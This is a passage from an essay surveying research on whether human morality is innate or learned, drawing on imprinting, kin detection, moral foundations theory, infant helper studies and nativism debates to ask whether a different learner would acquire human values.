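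McCabe describes a theory in which the crude preference draws the chick towards living things, and the chick then learns the features of whatever it finds there through imprinting. In nature that will nearly always be its mother. The chick becomes attached to one hen, although its genes contain nothing that distinguishes her from other hens. Birds can even become attached to an abstract relation. Ducklings that had imprinted on two objects of the same shape later preferred new pairs with matching shapes over new pairs with different shapes.

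In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025), Byrnes sketches a circuit that could do this. During the sensitive period, whenever a rough detector in the steering system picks up something mother-like, it sends a training signal to a particular learning circuit, which learns to respond strongly to whatever the bird is seeing. The training signals stop when the period ends, and the circuit keeps its settings. Its output travels along a genetically fixed route to the steering system, which rewards the bird for staying near anything that makes the circuit respond. The genes don't have to find where the bird's idea of its mother is stored, because they determine in advance which circuit will learn it.

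Byrnes warns that he has not read the imprinting literature deeply, and one detail looks doubtful. He puts the detector in the optic tectum, the bird's version of the superior colliculus. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* reports no significant difference in a marker of activity there between chicks that preferred the jungle fowl and chicks that preferred the scrambled version. The detector may be elsewhere, but the rest of the scheme would still work.

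Imprinting shows that genes can make an animal care about something it has to learn to recognise. But it is not clear evidence for general learning, because a chick learns to recognise its mother with a dedicated part of the brain, at a set age and for one purpose. Barrett and Kurzban would count that as a module whose function is to learn.

### From mothers to insults

The work on chicks led researchers to discover that newborn babies are attracted to face-like patterns, which may help explain how babies become attached to particular people. Adult social feelings are harder to explain. In one of Byrnes's examples, an acquaintance makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks you are stupid. The remark hurts, but no simple detector could pick it out by its sound. You have to understand the grammar, the politics and what she left unsaid, all of which you learned. Byrnes calls this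 a symbol grounding problem. The ideas in the learning system are like unlabelled entries in a huge database, and some of them must somehow set off innate reactions.

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes traces compassion, friendship, spite, norm-following and the sense of justice to innate reactions and drives in the steering system. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he proposes a way for learned ideas to trigger them. The pattern of activity for "his stomach is getting punched" partly overlaps with the pattern for "my stomach is getting punched", so seeing someone else take the punch should send a weak version of the cringe signal to the steering system. This gives the steering system a sign of another person's feelings in a form it can use.

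The response depends on the innate circuits that receive the signal. They might turn another person's pain into concern, or into pleasure if the person is a rival. A circuit for envy could make someone else's happiness unpleasant. Two species could have the same overlap between "his" pain and "mine" and respond to it in opposite ways. The proposal shows that evolved social drives could work in a brain that learns most of its ideas, but the case that they do work this way rests mostly on introspection and on Byrnes's failure to think of another mechanism that would fit the rest of his theory.

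### Are values heritable?

Miller thinks Turner and Pope have misunderstood how genes build things. Genes produce hearts and retinas even though nothing in the body examines the finished organ and copies its design back into the genes. Gene variants spread when they build a slightly better organ, and after many generations the result can be very complex. Thousands of genes and regulatory elements help build a finger, in ways nobody fully understands. Miller sees no more reason to doubt that genes could produce an abstract fear of death than to doubt that they produce fingers.

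Turner agrees that evolution has made people afraid when death seems likely, but denies that it did so through a circuit tied to the concept of death. The analogy with organs doesn't answer him, because such a circuit would have to connect to a concept whose position in the brain depends on what the person has learned, and a heart doesn't have to connect to anything like that. A commenter in the same discussion contrasted the blink reflex, which seems to have its own inherited circuit, with the desire for dollar bills. Genes must contribute to that desire somehow, but not by building a banknote detector.

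Miller's other evidence comes from studies of twins and adopted children. The heritability of a trait is the proportion of the variation in a population that is due to genetic differences. Miller cites a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins, in which the average heritability was 49 per cent. Moral, political and religious values are moderately heritable, and growing up in the same household has little effect on many of them. Heritability also tends to rise with age. For intelligence, it rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to 80 per cent in adulthood, and in one study the heritability of helpful behaviour increased between the ages of two and seven. Miller takes this as evidence against any theory in which genes set up a few crude drives before birth and everything else is learned from experience.

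The other side can accept all of these figures. Pope guesses that genes account for about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values, and says his theory is about how they do it. Byrnes expects heritability to rise with age. Suppose Alice has innate drives that would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her, but she never hears any during a sheltered childhood. As an adult she meets more people and reads more, and eventually finds the ideas that suit her. The drives can also change with age, as sexual desire does at puberty.

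Heritability is also different from innateness. Almost everyone is born with two legs, and most people who have only one lost the other through injury or disease. The heritability of the number of legs is therefore low, even though having two is innate. A trait can also be heritable because genes affect it indirectly. Cannell mentions basketball, which runs in families partly because height does. Twin studies are strong evidence that upbringing alone doesn't determine a person's values, but they can't establish whether the genes work through specialised moral mechanisms or general drives, or how far the values that all humans share would differ in another species.

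### The same learner with different drives

Even if people learn nearly all their mental abilities, a good learner would not necessarily arrive at human values. *Two subsystems* asks why a human cortex learns things useful to humans and a squirrel's cortex learns things useful to squirrels, if both learn in roughly the same way. Byrnes's answer, which he admits is oversimplified, is that the human brainstem rewards high social status and the squirrel brainstem rewards burying nuts in the autumn. Similarly, one learning program can master either chess or Go, depending on what it is rewarded for. A squirrel with a much better cortex would presumably become better at hoarding, and it might come to understand human friendship quite well without wanting it.

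Some drives may be necessary for intelligence of any kind. Byrnes suggests curiosity, perhaps combined with a tendency to pay attention to certain things, since a learner with undirected curiosity could spend its life finding patterns in clouds. He does not think intelligence requires love, guilt or a sense of fairness, because some sociopaths understand the world and other people perfectly well but seem to lack some of the usual social feelings. He bases this on a couple of people he has known rather than on a study.

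If Cannell is right, some values could be widespread without being innate. He thinks people have no innate fear of death and don't need one. Whatever a creature wants, it will usually do better with more power over what happens, and a dead creature has none, so anyone who understands death will want to avoid it. The same reasoning could lead many different minds to keep their promises, because nobody trades for long with a known cheat. But it gives them no reason to keep a promise they could safely break. To care about another person for her own sake, a creature needs a suitable drive or some process that turns a useful habit into an end in itself.

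The more innate drives there are, and the more specific they are, the more morality depends on a species' history. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* proposes that evolution gave the brain many highly specific "cost functions", measures of success or failure that train different parts of the cortex for an animal's way of life. If that is right, people have more than "a few innate drives", and the general-learning view is close to evolutionary psychology, except that the specialisation is in what people find rewarding rather than in how they reason. If there are only a handful of social drives, such as comfort in company and distress at another's cry, children must get much more of their morality from the people around them.

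## Is moral judgment made of separate evolved parts?

Researchers have to look at particular moral judgments to find out how specific the innate part of morality is. The most precise case concerns siblings. By Hamilton's rule, genes that lead people to help their siblings can spread. Genes that lead people to mate with their siblings tend to die out, because the children of close relatives are less healthy on average. Selection should therefore have given people some way to recognize their siblings.

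### How people recognise their siblings

In *The architecture of human kin detection*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) propose that the mind uses two cues to estimate how closely related a person is to each familiar individual. The first is seeing one's own mother care for a newborn, since a baby she nurses is almost certainly hers. Younger siblings were not alive when the older ones were babies, so they rely on the second cue, the number of years the two children lived together while growing up. The estimate, which the paper calls a kinship index, feeds one system that governs helping and another that governs sexual attraction.

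On this account, a child learns who her siblings are, much as a chick learns who its mother is, but she does not learn which cues to use. She could not discover which cues predict relatedness without already knowing who was related to her.

More than 600 people, mostly young adults, took the tests. Some counted the favours they had done each sibling in the past month and rated their willingness to donate a kidney. Some rated their disgust at imagining sexual contact with a sibling. Others ranked 19 acts by how wrong they were, including consensual sex and marriage between a brother and sister they did not know. The researchers assumed that participants had seen their mother care for an infant sibling if they had lived with that sibling from its birth and were certain that the two of them shared a mother.

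The table shows how strongly each response correlated with years of living together. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Response | Had not seen mother's early care | Had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Helping the sibling | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Disgust, ranked against other acts | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust, rated by men | 0.24 | −0.18 |
| Condemnation of incest between strangers | 0.38 | −0.01 |

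The number of years people had lived together affected only those without the better cue. People who had that cue were helpful and averse to incest however long they had shared a home, while the others needed 14 to 18 years to reach the same level. Lieberman and her co-authors infer that a single estimate underlies all four responses, because the effects of the two cues didn't simply add up, as they should if each cue acted on each response directly.

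Condemnation of incest rose only with years spent living with a sibling of the opposite sex, and years together did not make people harsher about unrelated offences such as robbery. Both findings count against the explanation that a strict or religious upbringing makes people both live with their siblings for longer and disapprove of incest. Among people with older step- or adoptive siblings, who knew they were not biologically related, years together still predicted helpfulness and, in men, disgust. These groups were tiny, with 22 and 16 sibling pairs. The evidence about condemnation is also thin, because it comes from 74 people and the difference between the two columns in that row is not statistically significant when tested as an interaction.

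Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016), in *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*, repeated the work on helping with six samples from California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina. The pattern was clear in five samples and borderline in the one from Argentina. Seeing one's father care for the baby made no detectable difference. People's stated degree of relatedness also predicted helping independently of the two cues, so the cues don't fully explain it. Lieberman was also an author of this study, which did not test moral judgment. A small study by another group, *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, did test it, but the results did not fit the theory. Time spent with a same-sex sibling affected moral judgments of incest, while time with an opposite-sex sibling did not.

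### Growing up together on a kibbutz

The Finnish social scientist Edward Westermarck had already proposed in 1891 that childhood closeness dulls sexual desire. The best-known evidence comes from Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements where children of the same age used to eat, study and sleep in one house. Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people from kibbutzim and found only 14 between members of the same peer group. *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* adds that in 12 of those 14 marriages, the couple had joined the same group only after the age of three.

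Those numbers are not decisive without an estimate of how many such marriages to expect. People on a kibbutz had few peers and met many other possible partners, for instance in the army. Shor (2015), in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim*, cites a reanalysis by John Hartung in which the rate was close to chance. Marriage is also a poor measure of desire. Shor and Simchai (2009), in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, interviewed 60 people who had grown up in the communal system. More than half remembered a moderate or strong attraction to at least one peer, and almost none reported aversion. Many had held back for fear of upsetting the group.

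In a later survey of 49 people raised on kibbutzim, men were less attracted to the women they had lived with longest, as Westermarck would expect, but women were more attracted to the men they had lived with longest. Respondents also judged sex between siblings far more harshly than sex between peers, although peers had spent more time together. Shor takes this as evidence for a social script. The kin-detection theory can partly explain the difference in judgments, since an older sibling would have seen the younger one as a baby with their mother and a peer would not, but this does not explain the women's answers.

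I give more weight to the sibling studies than to the kibbutz evidence, but they explain less of morality than they might seem to. Lieberman and her colleagues treat the condemnation of strangers for incest as a by-product of personal aversion. But something else must turn that aversion into a moral rule, because a man can find the thought of sleeping with his sister revolting without thinking that others must refrain, just as he can hate oysters without wanting to stop others from eating them.

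### Moral foundations

Moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Craig Joseph and Jesse Graham developed, is much broader. It holds that people have several innate sensitivities that each make certain norms easy to learn and certain acts feel wrong. *Moral Foundations Predict Religious Orientations in New Zealand* sums up the theory by saying that genes supply a "first draft" of the moral mind, which culture then revises. The origins in the table are the theory's proposals, as *Do Binding Moral Foundations Predict a Hypothetical Moral Behavior?* and similar accounts describe them.

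| Foundation | Ancestral problem | Typical reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting children | Compassion |
| Fairness | Cooperating without being cheated | Gratitude, guilt, anger at cheats |
| Loyalty | Belonging to a group | Group pride, anger at traitors |
| Authority | Living in a hierarchy | Respect, fear |
| Purity | Avoiding infection | Disgust |

Liberty is a possible sixth foundation. In American studies, liberals base their moral judgments mostly on care and fairness, known as the individualising foundations, while conservatives give similar weight to all five, including the "binding" foundations of loyalty, authority and purity.

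Most of the evidence comes from a questionnaire. If five sensitivities vary in strength from person to person, the answers should fall into five clusters, but often they don't. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, analysed answers from 11,496 people and found that no existing model fitted well. Their own model has seven foundations, separating purity from sanctity and loyalty to one's clan from loyalty to one's country. According to *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, the five-cluster model also failed in a study of 27 countries.

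In 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues published a revised questionnaire that splits fairness into equality, which means everyone gets the same, and proportionality, which means people get what they have earned. With care, loyalty, authority and purity, this makes six foundations. The new version performed better than the old one across 19 countries, but some scales remain weaker than others. In *The immorality of too much money*, Argentine participants answered the care questions more consistently than the purity questions (0.86 against 0.68, where the maximum is 1). PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* notes that the research behind the revision reached only people educated enough to complete an online survey.

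Even a better questionnaire would not show how many mechanisms people have, because clusters only show which attitudes vary together across a population. Two mechanisms that always vary together would look like one, and in a country with a strong nationalist movement, a single mechanism for loyalty might look like two. The clusters could also come from motives that aren't specific to morality. Strupp-Levitsky, Noorbaloochi and colleagues (2020), in *Moral "foundations" as the product of motivated social cognition*, link the binding foundations to a need to reduce uncertainty and threat, and the individualising ones to empathy. That would fit quite well with the general-learning view, which proposes a small set of drives.

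### A grammar of right and wrong

The legal scholar John Mikhail and the psychologist Marc Hauser looked for something innate in the form of moral judgments rather than in their subject matter. English speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. According to the theory of universal moral grammar, people likewise judge actions by unconscious rules, and part of this rule system is innate.

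Two versions of the trolley problem show how it would work. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. Ned can divert it onto a side track that loops back towards the five, but a heavy man is standing on the loop, and his body would stop the trolley. Oscar faces the same choice, except that a heavy object on the loop would stop the trolley, and a man is standing in front of the object. In both cases, diverting the trolley kills one man and saves five people.

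The mind would first work out what each action causes, and in what order. It would then label the effects as good or bad, and sort them into the agent's goals, the means to those goals and the side effects. Ned needs the trolley to hit the man, so hitting him is a means. Oscar's plan would work just as well if the man were not there, so the man's death is a side effect. Finally, the mind would apply its rules. One forbids harming someone as a means, so Ned's act would be judged forbidden. Another permits harm as a side effect if it prevents a greater harm and there is no better way, so Oscar's act would be judged permissible.

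Hauser, Mikhail and colleagues put such cases to several thousand people online and reported the results in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007). Of those who read about Ned, 56 per cent thought his act permissible, compared with 72 per cent for Oscar. Most people who judged a pair of cases differently could not give an adequate reason for the difference.

The difference is in the predicted direction, but a majority approved of what the grammar forbids. It is also small compared with the best-known contrast in the same study, in which 85 per cent allowed a passenger to turn a trolley away from five people and towards one, but only 12 per cent allowed a man to push someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley. The gap falls from 73 points to 16 when nobody is pushed, so the distinction between means and side effects can explain only part of the larger gap.

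The order of the steps in Mikhail's scheme is doubtful too. The philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme without caring how it affects the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82 per cent said he had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23 per cent said he had helped it intentionally. The moral verdict seems to affect the judgment of intention, which Mikhail's scheme puts first. Even if people do follow unconscious rules, they may have learned them, perhaps in childhood from the way adults assign blame.

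### Is every wrong a kind of harm?

Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein think moral judgment needs only one template, in which someone intentionally harms a vulnerable victim. According to their dyadic theory, the better an act fits this template, the more immoral it seems. The theory concerns perceived harm. For example, someone who condemns blasphemy may sincerely believe that it damages souls or corrupts the young.

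Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward tested this in *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (2014) with acts that researchers had designed to be offensive but harmless. Participants were more likely to see victims in these acts when they had to answer quickly. If people invented victims afterwards to justify their disapproval, they should have seen more of them when given extra time. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* also draws on child development. Toddlers dislike seeing others suffer but are happy to touch faeces, and a child can learn that pork is forbidden only after adopting a whole worldview. The paper therefore treats impurity as a "higher-order harm" that culture builds on the simpler kind.

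Comparisons between harm and purity are often unfair because the examples differ in more than one way. *Harming Ourselves and Defiling Others* contrasts sticking a pin into a child's palm with cooking and eating human flesh. The first act is done to someone else, while the second mainly involves the person who does it. A follow-up, *The relevance of moral norms in distinct relational contexts*, separated the type of violation from who it was done to. Ratings of harm predicted ratings of wrongness about equally well whether people acted on themselves or on others, which supports Gray and Schein's view. But ratings of impurity also predicted wrongness after accounting for harm, and did so more strongly for acts done to oneself.

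In a story of Haidt's, Julie and her brother Mark have sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Many people insist that this was wrong even after an interviewer has rebutted all their reasons. Haidt took this as a sign that a gut feeling had produced their verdict. Edward Royzman and colleagues later found that many participants did not believe the affair was harmless, which favours the dyadic theory. The kin-detection results are harder for that theory to explain. The number of years a woman has lived with her own brother seems to affect how strongly she condemns such couples, even though it gives her no information about whether Julie was hurt. Gray and Schein could answer that her disgust makes her see more harm, but then a separate mechanism would be causing her to perceive that harm.

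If "harm" can include damage to a soul, a flag or the social order, it is also hard to imagine a wrong that would refute the theory. The claim is most testable when researchers measure perceived harm separately and check whether it predicts condemnation better than the alternatives.

### Moral judgment in the scanner

Brain imaging might show whether the foundations are separate, although the theory's founders never claimed that each has its own spot in the brain. Khoudary, Hanna and colleagues (2022), in *A functional neuroimaging investigation of Moral Foundations Theory*, scanned 27 people as they rated short descriptions of wrongdoing. The researchers looked for statistically independent patterns of brain activity. They did not find one pattern per foundation, which would have been the best result for the theory, or a division between individualising and binding foundations, which would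 have been the next best. Purity stood apart in one pattern, and the individualising and binding groups differed only after the researchers removed authority from the binding group, a comparison they chose after seeing the first results.

Hopp, Sinnott-Armstrong, Weber and colleagues (2023) tested 64 people in *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology*. Stories about every kind of moral wrong activated areas that people also use to understand other minds, more than stories about breaches of convention such as drinking coffee with a spoon. Activity within these shared areas also differed between kinds of wrong, and a computer program could tell from a person's brain activity which moral foundation a story violated. In UC Santa Barbara's *Moral reasoning displays characteristic patterns in the brain*, Hopp compares this to a visual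 region that responds to both houses and faces, but in distinguishable patterns.

The program's success shows that the brain represents the stories differently, but not that it judges them with different mechanisms. Stories about purity tend to mention bodies and food, and stories about authority tend to mention teachers and bosses, so even a single mechanism for judging wrongs would receive different inputs. Even a truly specialised pattern could be learned rather than evolved, as the brain's response to written words shows.

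### Knowing what is wrong and caring about it

Studies of people with psychopathy, who feel little guilt or empathy and often exploit others, offer better evidence for one division, between moral knowledge and moral motivation. In early studies, psychopathic prisoners rated both moral wrongs and breaches of convention as seriously wrong, which suggested that they could not tell the two apart. But a prisoner who hopes for release has good reason to call everything wrong. Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) removed that incentive by telling 109 offenders how many of the acts on a list were moral wrongs and asking which they were. Overall psychopathy scores no longer predicted mistakes, although some components of the score did. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, by Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), reported that psychopathic offenders gave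 much the same answers to trolley-like dilemmas as other people.

Adults who suffer damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes often become irresponsible and insensitive to others, but can usually still explain what a person ought to do. Early damage may be worse. Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) described two adults whose frontal lobes had been injured before they were 16 months old. Both had normal intelligence and had grown up in stable homes, but they lied and stole without remorse. Unlike people injured as adults, they also reasoned about moral dilemmas at a level typical of children.

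One explanation is that children need the right emotional reactions to learn moral rules, but adults who have already learned the rules can retain them without those reactions. Psychopathy doesn't fit this explanation well, because its emotional deficits usually appear in childhood, yet people with psychopathy still seem to learn the rules. Two patients are too few to settle the matter, but the adult cases make it hard to attribute moral judgment and moral concern to a single module.

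### Are the foundations heritable?

Moral values in general are moderately heritable, but estimates for the moral foundations conflict. In *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations*, Kevin Smith and colleagues (2017) found that people's scores changed considerably over time, and they found little evidence that the foundations were heritable. *Testing heritability of moral foundations* (2023) combined data on 2,020 twins and used a method that separates lasting attitudes from noise in individual answers. It estimated heritability at 49 per cent for the individualising foundations as a group and 66 per cent for the binding ones.

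A trait can be innate and barely heritable, as having two legs is. Smith and his co-authors were therefore wrong to reason that if the foundations are innate modules, they must be at least partly heritable. The modules of evolutionary psychology belong to what Cosmides and Tooby (2013) call the "species-typical" design of the brain, which everyone shares. When selection strongly favours one design, the genes for it spread until nearly everybody has them, and they then explain hardly any of the remaining differences between people. High heritability isn't good evidence for a module either, because genes that make people anxious in general could make them value order and obedience without any mechanism specific to authority.

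The sibling studies show how badly a twin study could mislead. Suppose twins grow up with an older brother. Whether they are identical or fraternal, both live with him for the same number of years and get the same cue. If the kin-detection theory is right, an innate mechanism uses that cue to produce an aversion to incest, but a twin study would attribute the resulting differences between families to the shared home environment.

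## How much of morality do children learn?

Twin studies explain why people differ, so they reveal little about moral abilities that nearly everyone shares. To find out where those abilities come from, psychologists study children, preferably very young ones who have had little chance to learn.

Moral nativism is the view that moral judgment, or some of its content, is innate. A cautious nativist might mean only that children are born ready to learn norms, which are rules about what one must or may do, including those about queueing and table manners. A bolder nativist thinks children are also disposed from birth to treat some norms as moral, and so different in kind from etiquette. The boldest nativists think specific moral ideas are innate too, such as the idea that it is wrong to hurt an innocent person. The philosophers Edouard Machery and Ron Mallon drew similar distinctions in *Evolution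 of Morality* (2010) and concluded that only the innate capacity for norms had reasonable support.

Evidence about the capacity for moral judgment may reveal little about the content of those judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* points out that people might have evolved to make moral judgments and still reach particular conclusions by reflection, as they do in physics. Or the capacity might be a by-product of general intelligence, while inherited emotions have shaped what people condemn. If children learn the content of morality from their society, a learner with different innate drives would have a better chance of acquiring human morality than if children start out with some of that content.

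### Helpers and hinderers

The most famous evidence for an innate contribution comes from a puppet show. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. In some scenes a second shape, the helper, pushed the climber up, and in others a third shape, the hinderer, pushed it back down. An experimenter then offered the infant the helper and the hinderer. Of the ten-month-olds, 14 out of 16 reached for the helper, and so did all 12 six-month-olds. Infants had no such preference when the climber was replaced by an eyeless object that never moved by itself. In another experiment, seven out of eight infants at each age preferred the helper to a neutral character, and seven out of eight preferred the neutral character to the hinderer.

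Hamlin and her colleagues argued that these reactions share a crucial component with real moral judgment. In a passage that the science journalist Jason Goldman quotes, they note that the infant is "an unaffected, unrelated (and therefore unbiased) third party". In *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers*, Hamlin later defended an innate "moral core" that lasts throughout life and constrains what people learn later. But an infant who reaches for the helper may only be choosing a promising companion, which does not require thinking that the hinderer did something wrong.

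Other laboratories had trouble getting the same result. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) used animated films of the hill and had detailed advice from Hamlin. Half of their 32 infants reached for the helper. ManyBabies, a consortium that repeats infant experiments in many laboratories at once, then made a much larger attempt. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories, with usable data from 567, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. The helper was chosen by 49 per cent. In the control condition with an inanimate object, 56 per cent chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

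A press release from the University of Munich, which took part in the study, was headlined *Study Challenges the Idea of Innate Morality*. Hamlin and other members of the consortium are more cautious. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) write that they could not tell whether infants lack the preference, the hill scene is a poor way to reveal it, or something else interfered, such as the COVID-19 pandemic.

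Hamlin's group has since had success with a different scene. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, tested infants at home over video calls. A bear dropped its ball, and one rabbit always rolled it back while another always ran off with it. Of 24 infants, 22 later looked longer at the helpful rabbit. When one of the rabbits behaved out of character in one of five scenes, the preference weakened or disappeared. If the preference reflects an opinion of others, that opinion is evidently fragile at eleven months. It is also puzzling that Hamlin has recently struggled to repeat classic findings in the laboratory but not online, as discussed in *Episode 32*, an interview on the podcast It's Innate.

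*Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* combines 181 results from 4,036 infants and toddlers, and estimates that 64 per cent prefer the more helpful, kind or fair character, compared with 93 per cent in the 2007 experiment with the climber. The analysis detected no publication bias but found smaller effects in larger studies, a pattern that can arise when small studies are published mainly if they find an effect. The preference is probably real on average, but much weaker than it first seemed.

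Even a reliable preference at six months could be learned, because babies have already received a great deal of help by then. Geraci, Surian and colleagues therefore tested babies about five days old at a hospital in Sicily (*Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, 2025). Two animations played side by side. In one, a grey ball tried to climb a slope and a second ball pushed it to the top. In the other, the second ball pushed it to the bottom. Fourteen of the 18 newborns looked longer at the helping, for an average of 46 seconds against 30. When the first ball was inert, only six of 18 looked longer at the upward push. The researchers repeated the main condition with 18 more babies, and 14 again looked longer at the helping. They could not repeat the inert-ball control because the lead researcher changed universities and lost access to newborns.

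The newborns in Geraci and colleagues' study had almost certainly never seen anyone helped up a slope. But a ball that pushes another in the direction it was already heading also matches its movement, and the researchers accept that the newborns may have liked the match. They conclude that some preference is unlearned, but leave open whether it is moral.

If the newborn result holds up, it suggests a bias like the chick's inborn preference for hen-like shapes. The general-learning view can easily accommodate such a crude bias. A learner without it would at first attend to different things, and might need someone to direct its attention to helpful acts. Nobody has shown that adult morality depends on having the bias in infancy.

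### Do children know more than they are taught?

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children know more grammar than they could have learned from the speech around them, so some of it must be innate. In *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus*, John Mikhail, who has a theory of moral grammar, makes the same argument about right and wrong. He is replying to the philosopher Chandra Sripada, who in Mikhail's view wrongly assumed that children only have to learn simple commands such as "share your toys". Mikhail thinks even young children have something like a legal code, with abstract ideas of crime, contract and responsibility for injury, which parents do not explicitly teach them.

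An often-cited piece of evidence is that children distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. In interviews developed by the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues, a child might hear about one pupil who hits a classmate and another who comes to school in pyjamas. The interviewer then asks whether each act would be all right if the teacher allowed it. From the age of three or four, children tend to say that the pyjamas would be fine but the hitting would still be wrong, although few can have been explicitly taught the difference.

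Children do get clues about the distinction. The psychologist Judith Smetana watched toddlers in day-care centres. When one child hurt another or took a toy, the victim often protested, and adults talked about the harm. When a child broke a classroom rule, other children mostly ignored it, and adults talked about order. Children could notice this pattern without any innate idea of morality. They could also work out some of the distinction themselves, because a punch hurts even if the teacher has allowed it.

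The distinction may not be as clear as the interviews suggest, either. In a 2007 study cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Kelly and colleagues asked adults about whipping a drunken sailor. Many who condemned it on a modern ship accepted it on a ship 300 years ago, when it was ordinary discipline. For them, whether a clearly harmful act was wrong depended partly on custom.

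A learner with different drives could probably pick up the distinction from the same clues, since adults explain the two kinds of rule differently. But it might have to rely on those explanations, whereas a child who dislikes pain and is upset by another's crying has a reason to treat hitting as serious before any adult comments on it.

### Morality as a by-product

Prinz's *Is Morality Innate?* offers a non-nativist explanation for most of this evidence. He first asks what innate morality would look like, using animals as models. It might be as rigid as insect behaviour, so that certain rules should appear everywhere. It might take one of a few forms depending on circumstances, as with the blue-headed wrasse, a fish whose largest female turns male when the male leader dies. Or it might resemble the song of a starling, which can copy many other birds using an ability that evolved for learning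 songs.

Prinz thinks societies have built moralities out of sympathy, anger, disgust and a liking for company, which people inherit but which evolved for other purposes. He compares morality to a flea circus, where fleas can appear to play catch if the trainer coats a tiny ball with a chemical they dislike. Each flea pushes the ball away because it has inherited a dislike of the chemical, but it hasn't inherited the game of catch.

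Prinz finds no universal rule against harm. Among the Ilongot of the Philippines, a boy became a man by taking the head of an innocent person from another village, and women cheered him when he returned. Most societies forbid some violence, but no society could be stable otherwise, and people seldom gain much from hurting their neighbours. Prinz also rejects the suggestion that everyone follows the rule "do no harm unless something overrides it". He argues that if each culture can choose what overrides the rule, it forbids nothing in particular. A nativist could reply that people in most places expect a reason for hurting someone but not for leaving him alone, which is at least a weak bias.

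Prinz cites a survey of a large and varied sample of cultures in which only 44 per cent had a taboo on sex within the immediate family, although nearly all avoided it. He argues that a society can turn this aversion into a rule only by punishing offenders and teaching them to be ashamed. Societies can extend disgust in a similar way. People naturally find rotting meat disgusting, and a society that wants to forbid eating insects can emphasize how insects resemble it.

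Kim Sterelny, another philosopher, attacked the poverty argument in *Moral Nativism: A Sceptical Response* (2010). In his view, earlier generations have filled children's surroundings with stories, games, explanations and corrections, so children don't have to work out a moral code from scant evidence. They learn much as an apprentice learns a craft, by practising in a setting that other people have organised, and they can tell from their own emotional reactions when something has gone wrong.

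In *Moral Nativism*, Rex and Abrantes (2016) test such objections against two nativist programmes, one proposing a universal moral grammar and the other only a predisposition to moralise certain kinds of behaviour. The second is quite close to what Prinz accepts, since inborn disgust and sympathy would make some rules much easier to establish than others. Part of the remaining dispute is whether such emotions should be called moral.

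Machery and Mallon raise a different doubt, about whether moral judgment is a natural kind. Every known society has norms, and children learn them early, but it is much less clear that every society sets some norms apart as specifically moral. This distinction could be a product of particular cultures, as chivalry was.

Prinz argues that humans have no innate morality, but even if he is right, that would not make morality easy to teach to a learner unlike humans. He holds that to think an act wrong, one must be disposed to blame others for it and to feel guilt or shame for doing it oneself. Such a learner might lack these emotions, which he says humans have, and by his standard it could then know every rule and never make a moral judgment.

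### Inferring a rule from a few examples

People usually think it is worse to cause something bad than to let it happen. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Shaun Nichols and his colleagues work out in detail how a child could learn this subtle rule, and they think ordinary statistical reasoning is enough. Adults rarely explain the rule to children, so it would otherwise look like a good candidate for innate knowledge.

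Suppose a girl is trying to work out a rule about mess. The narrow version forbids her to make a mess and covers four kinds of case. The broad version also forbids her to leave a mess that someone else made, and covers eight kinds, including the original four. She hears adults object three times, each time to somebody who had made a mess. Both versions fit these objections, but if the broad one were in force, it would be something of a coincidence that nobody got into trouble for leaving someone else's mess.

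If each example is equally likely to be any of the cases a rule covers, the probability of seeing a particular set of *n* examples is

(1 / number of cases covered)ⁿ

The probability of the examples is (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, under the narrow rule and (1/8)³, or 1 in 512, under the broad rule, so they are eight times more likely under the narrow rule. Statisticians call this the size principle. To decide what to believe, the girl multiplies this eight-to-one ratio by the odds she gave the two rules beforehand. The table shows how quickly a few examples shift the odds toward the narrow rule, even for someone who first thought the broad rule ten times more probable.

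| Examples, all fitting the narrow rule | How many times likelier under the narrow rule | Probability of the narrow rule, starting from even odds | Starting from 10 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 67% | 17% |
| 3 | 8 | 89% | 44% |
| 5 | 32 | 97% | 76% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99.9% | 99% |

The calculation assumes that the examples are a fair sample of what the rule forbids. If adults object only to whatever they happen to notice, their silence about other people's mess is weaker evidence of what the rule allows.

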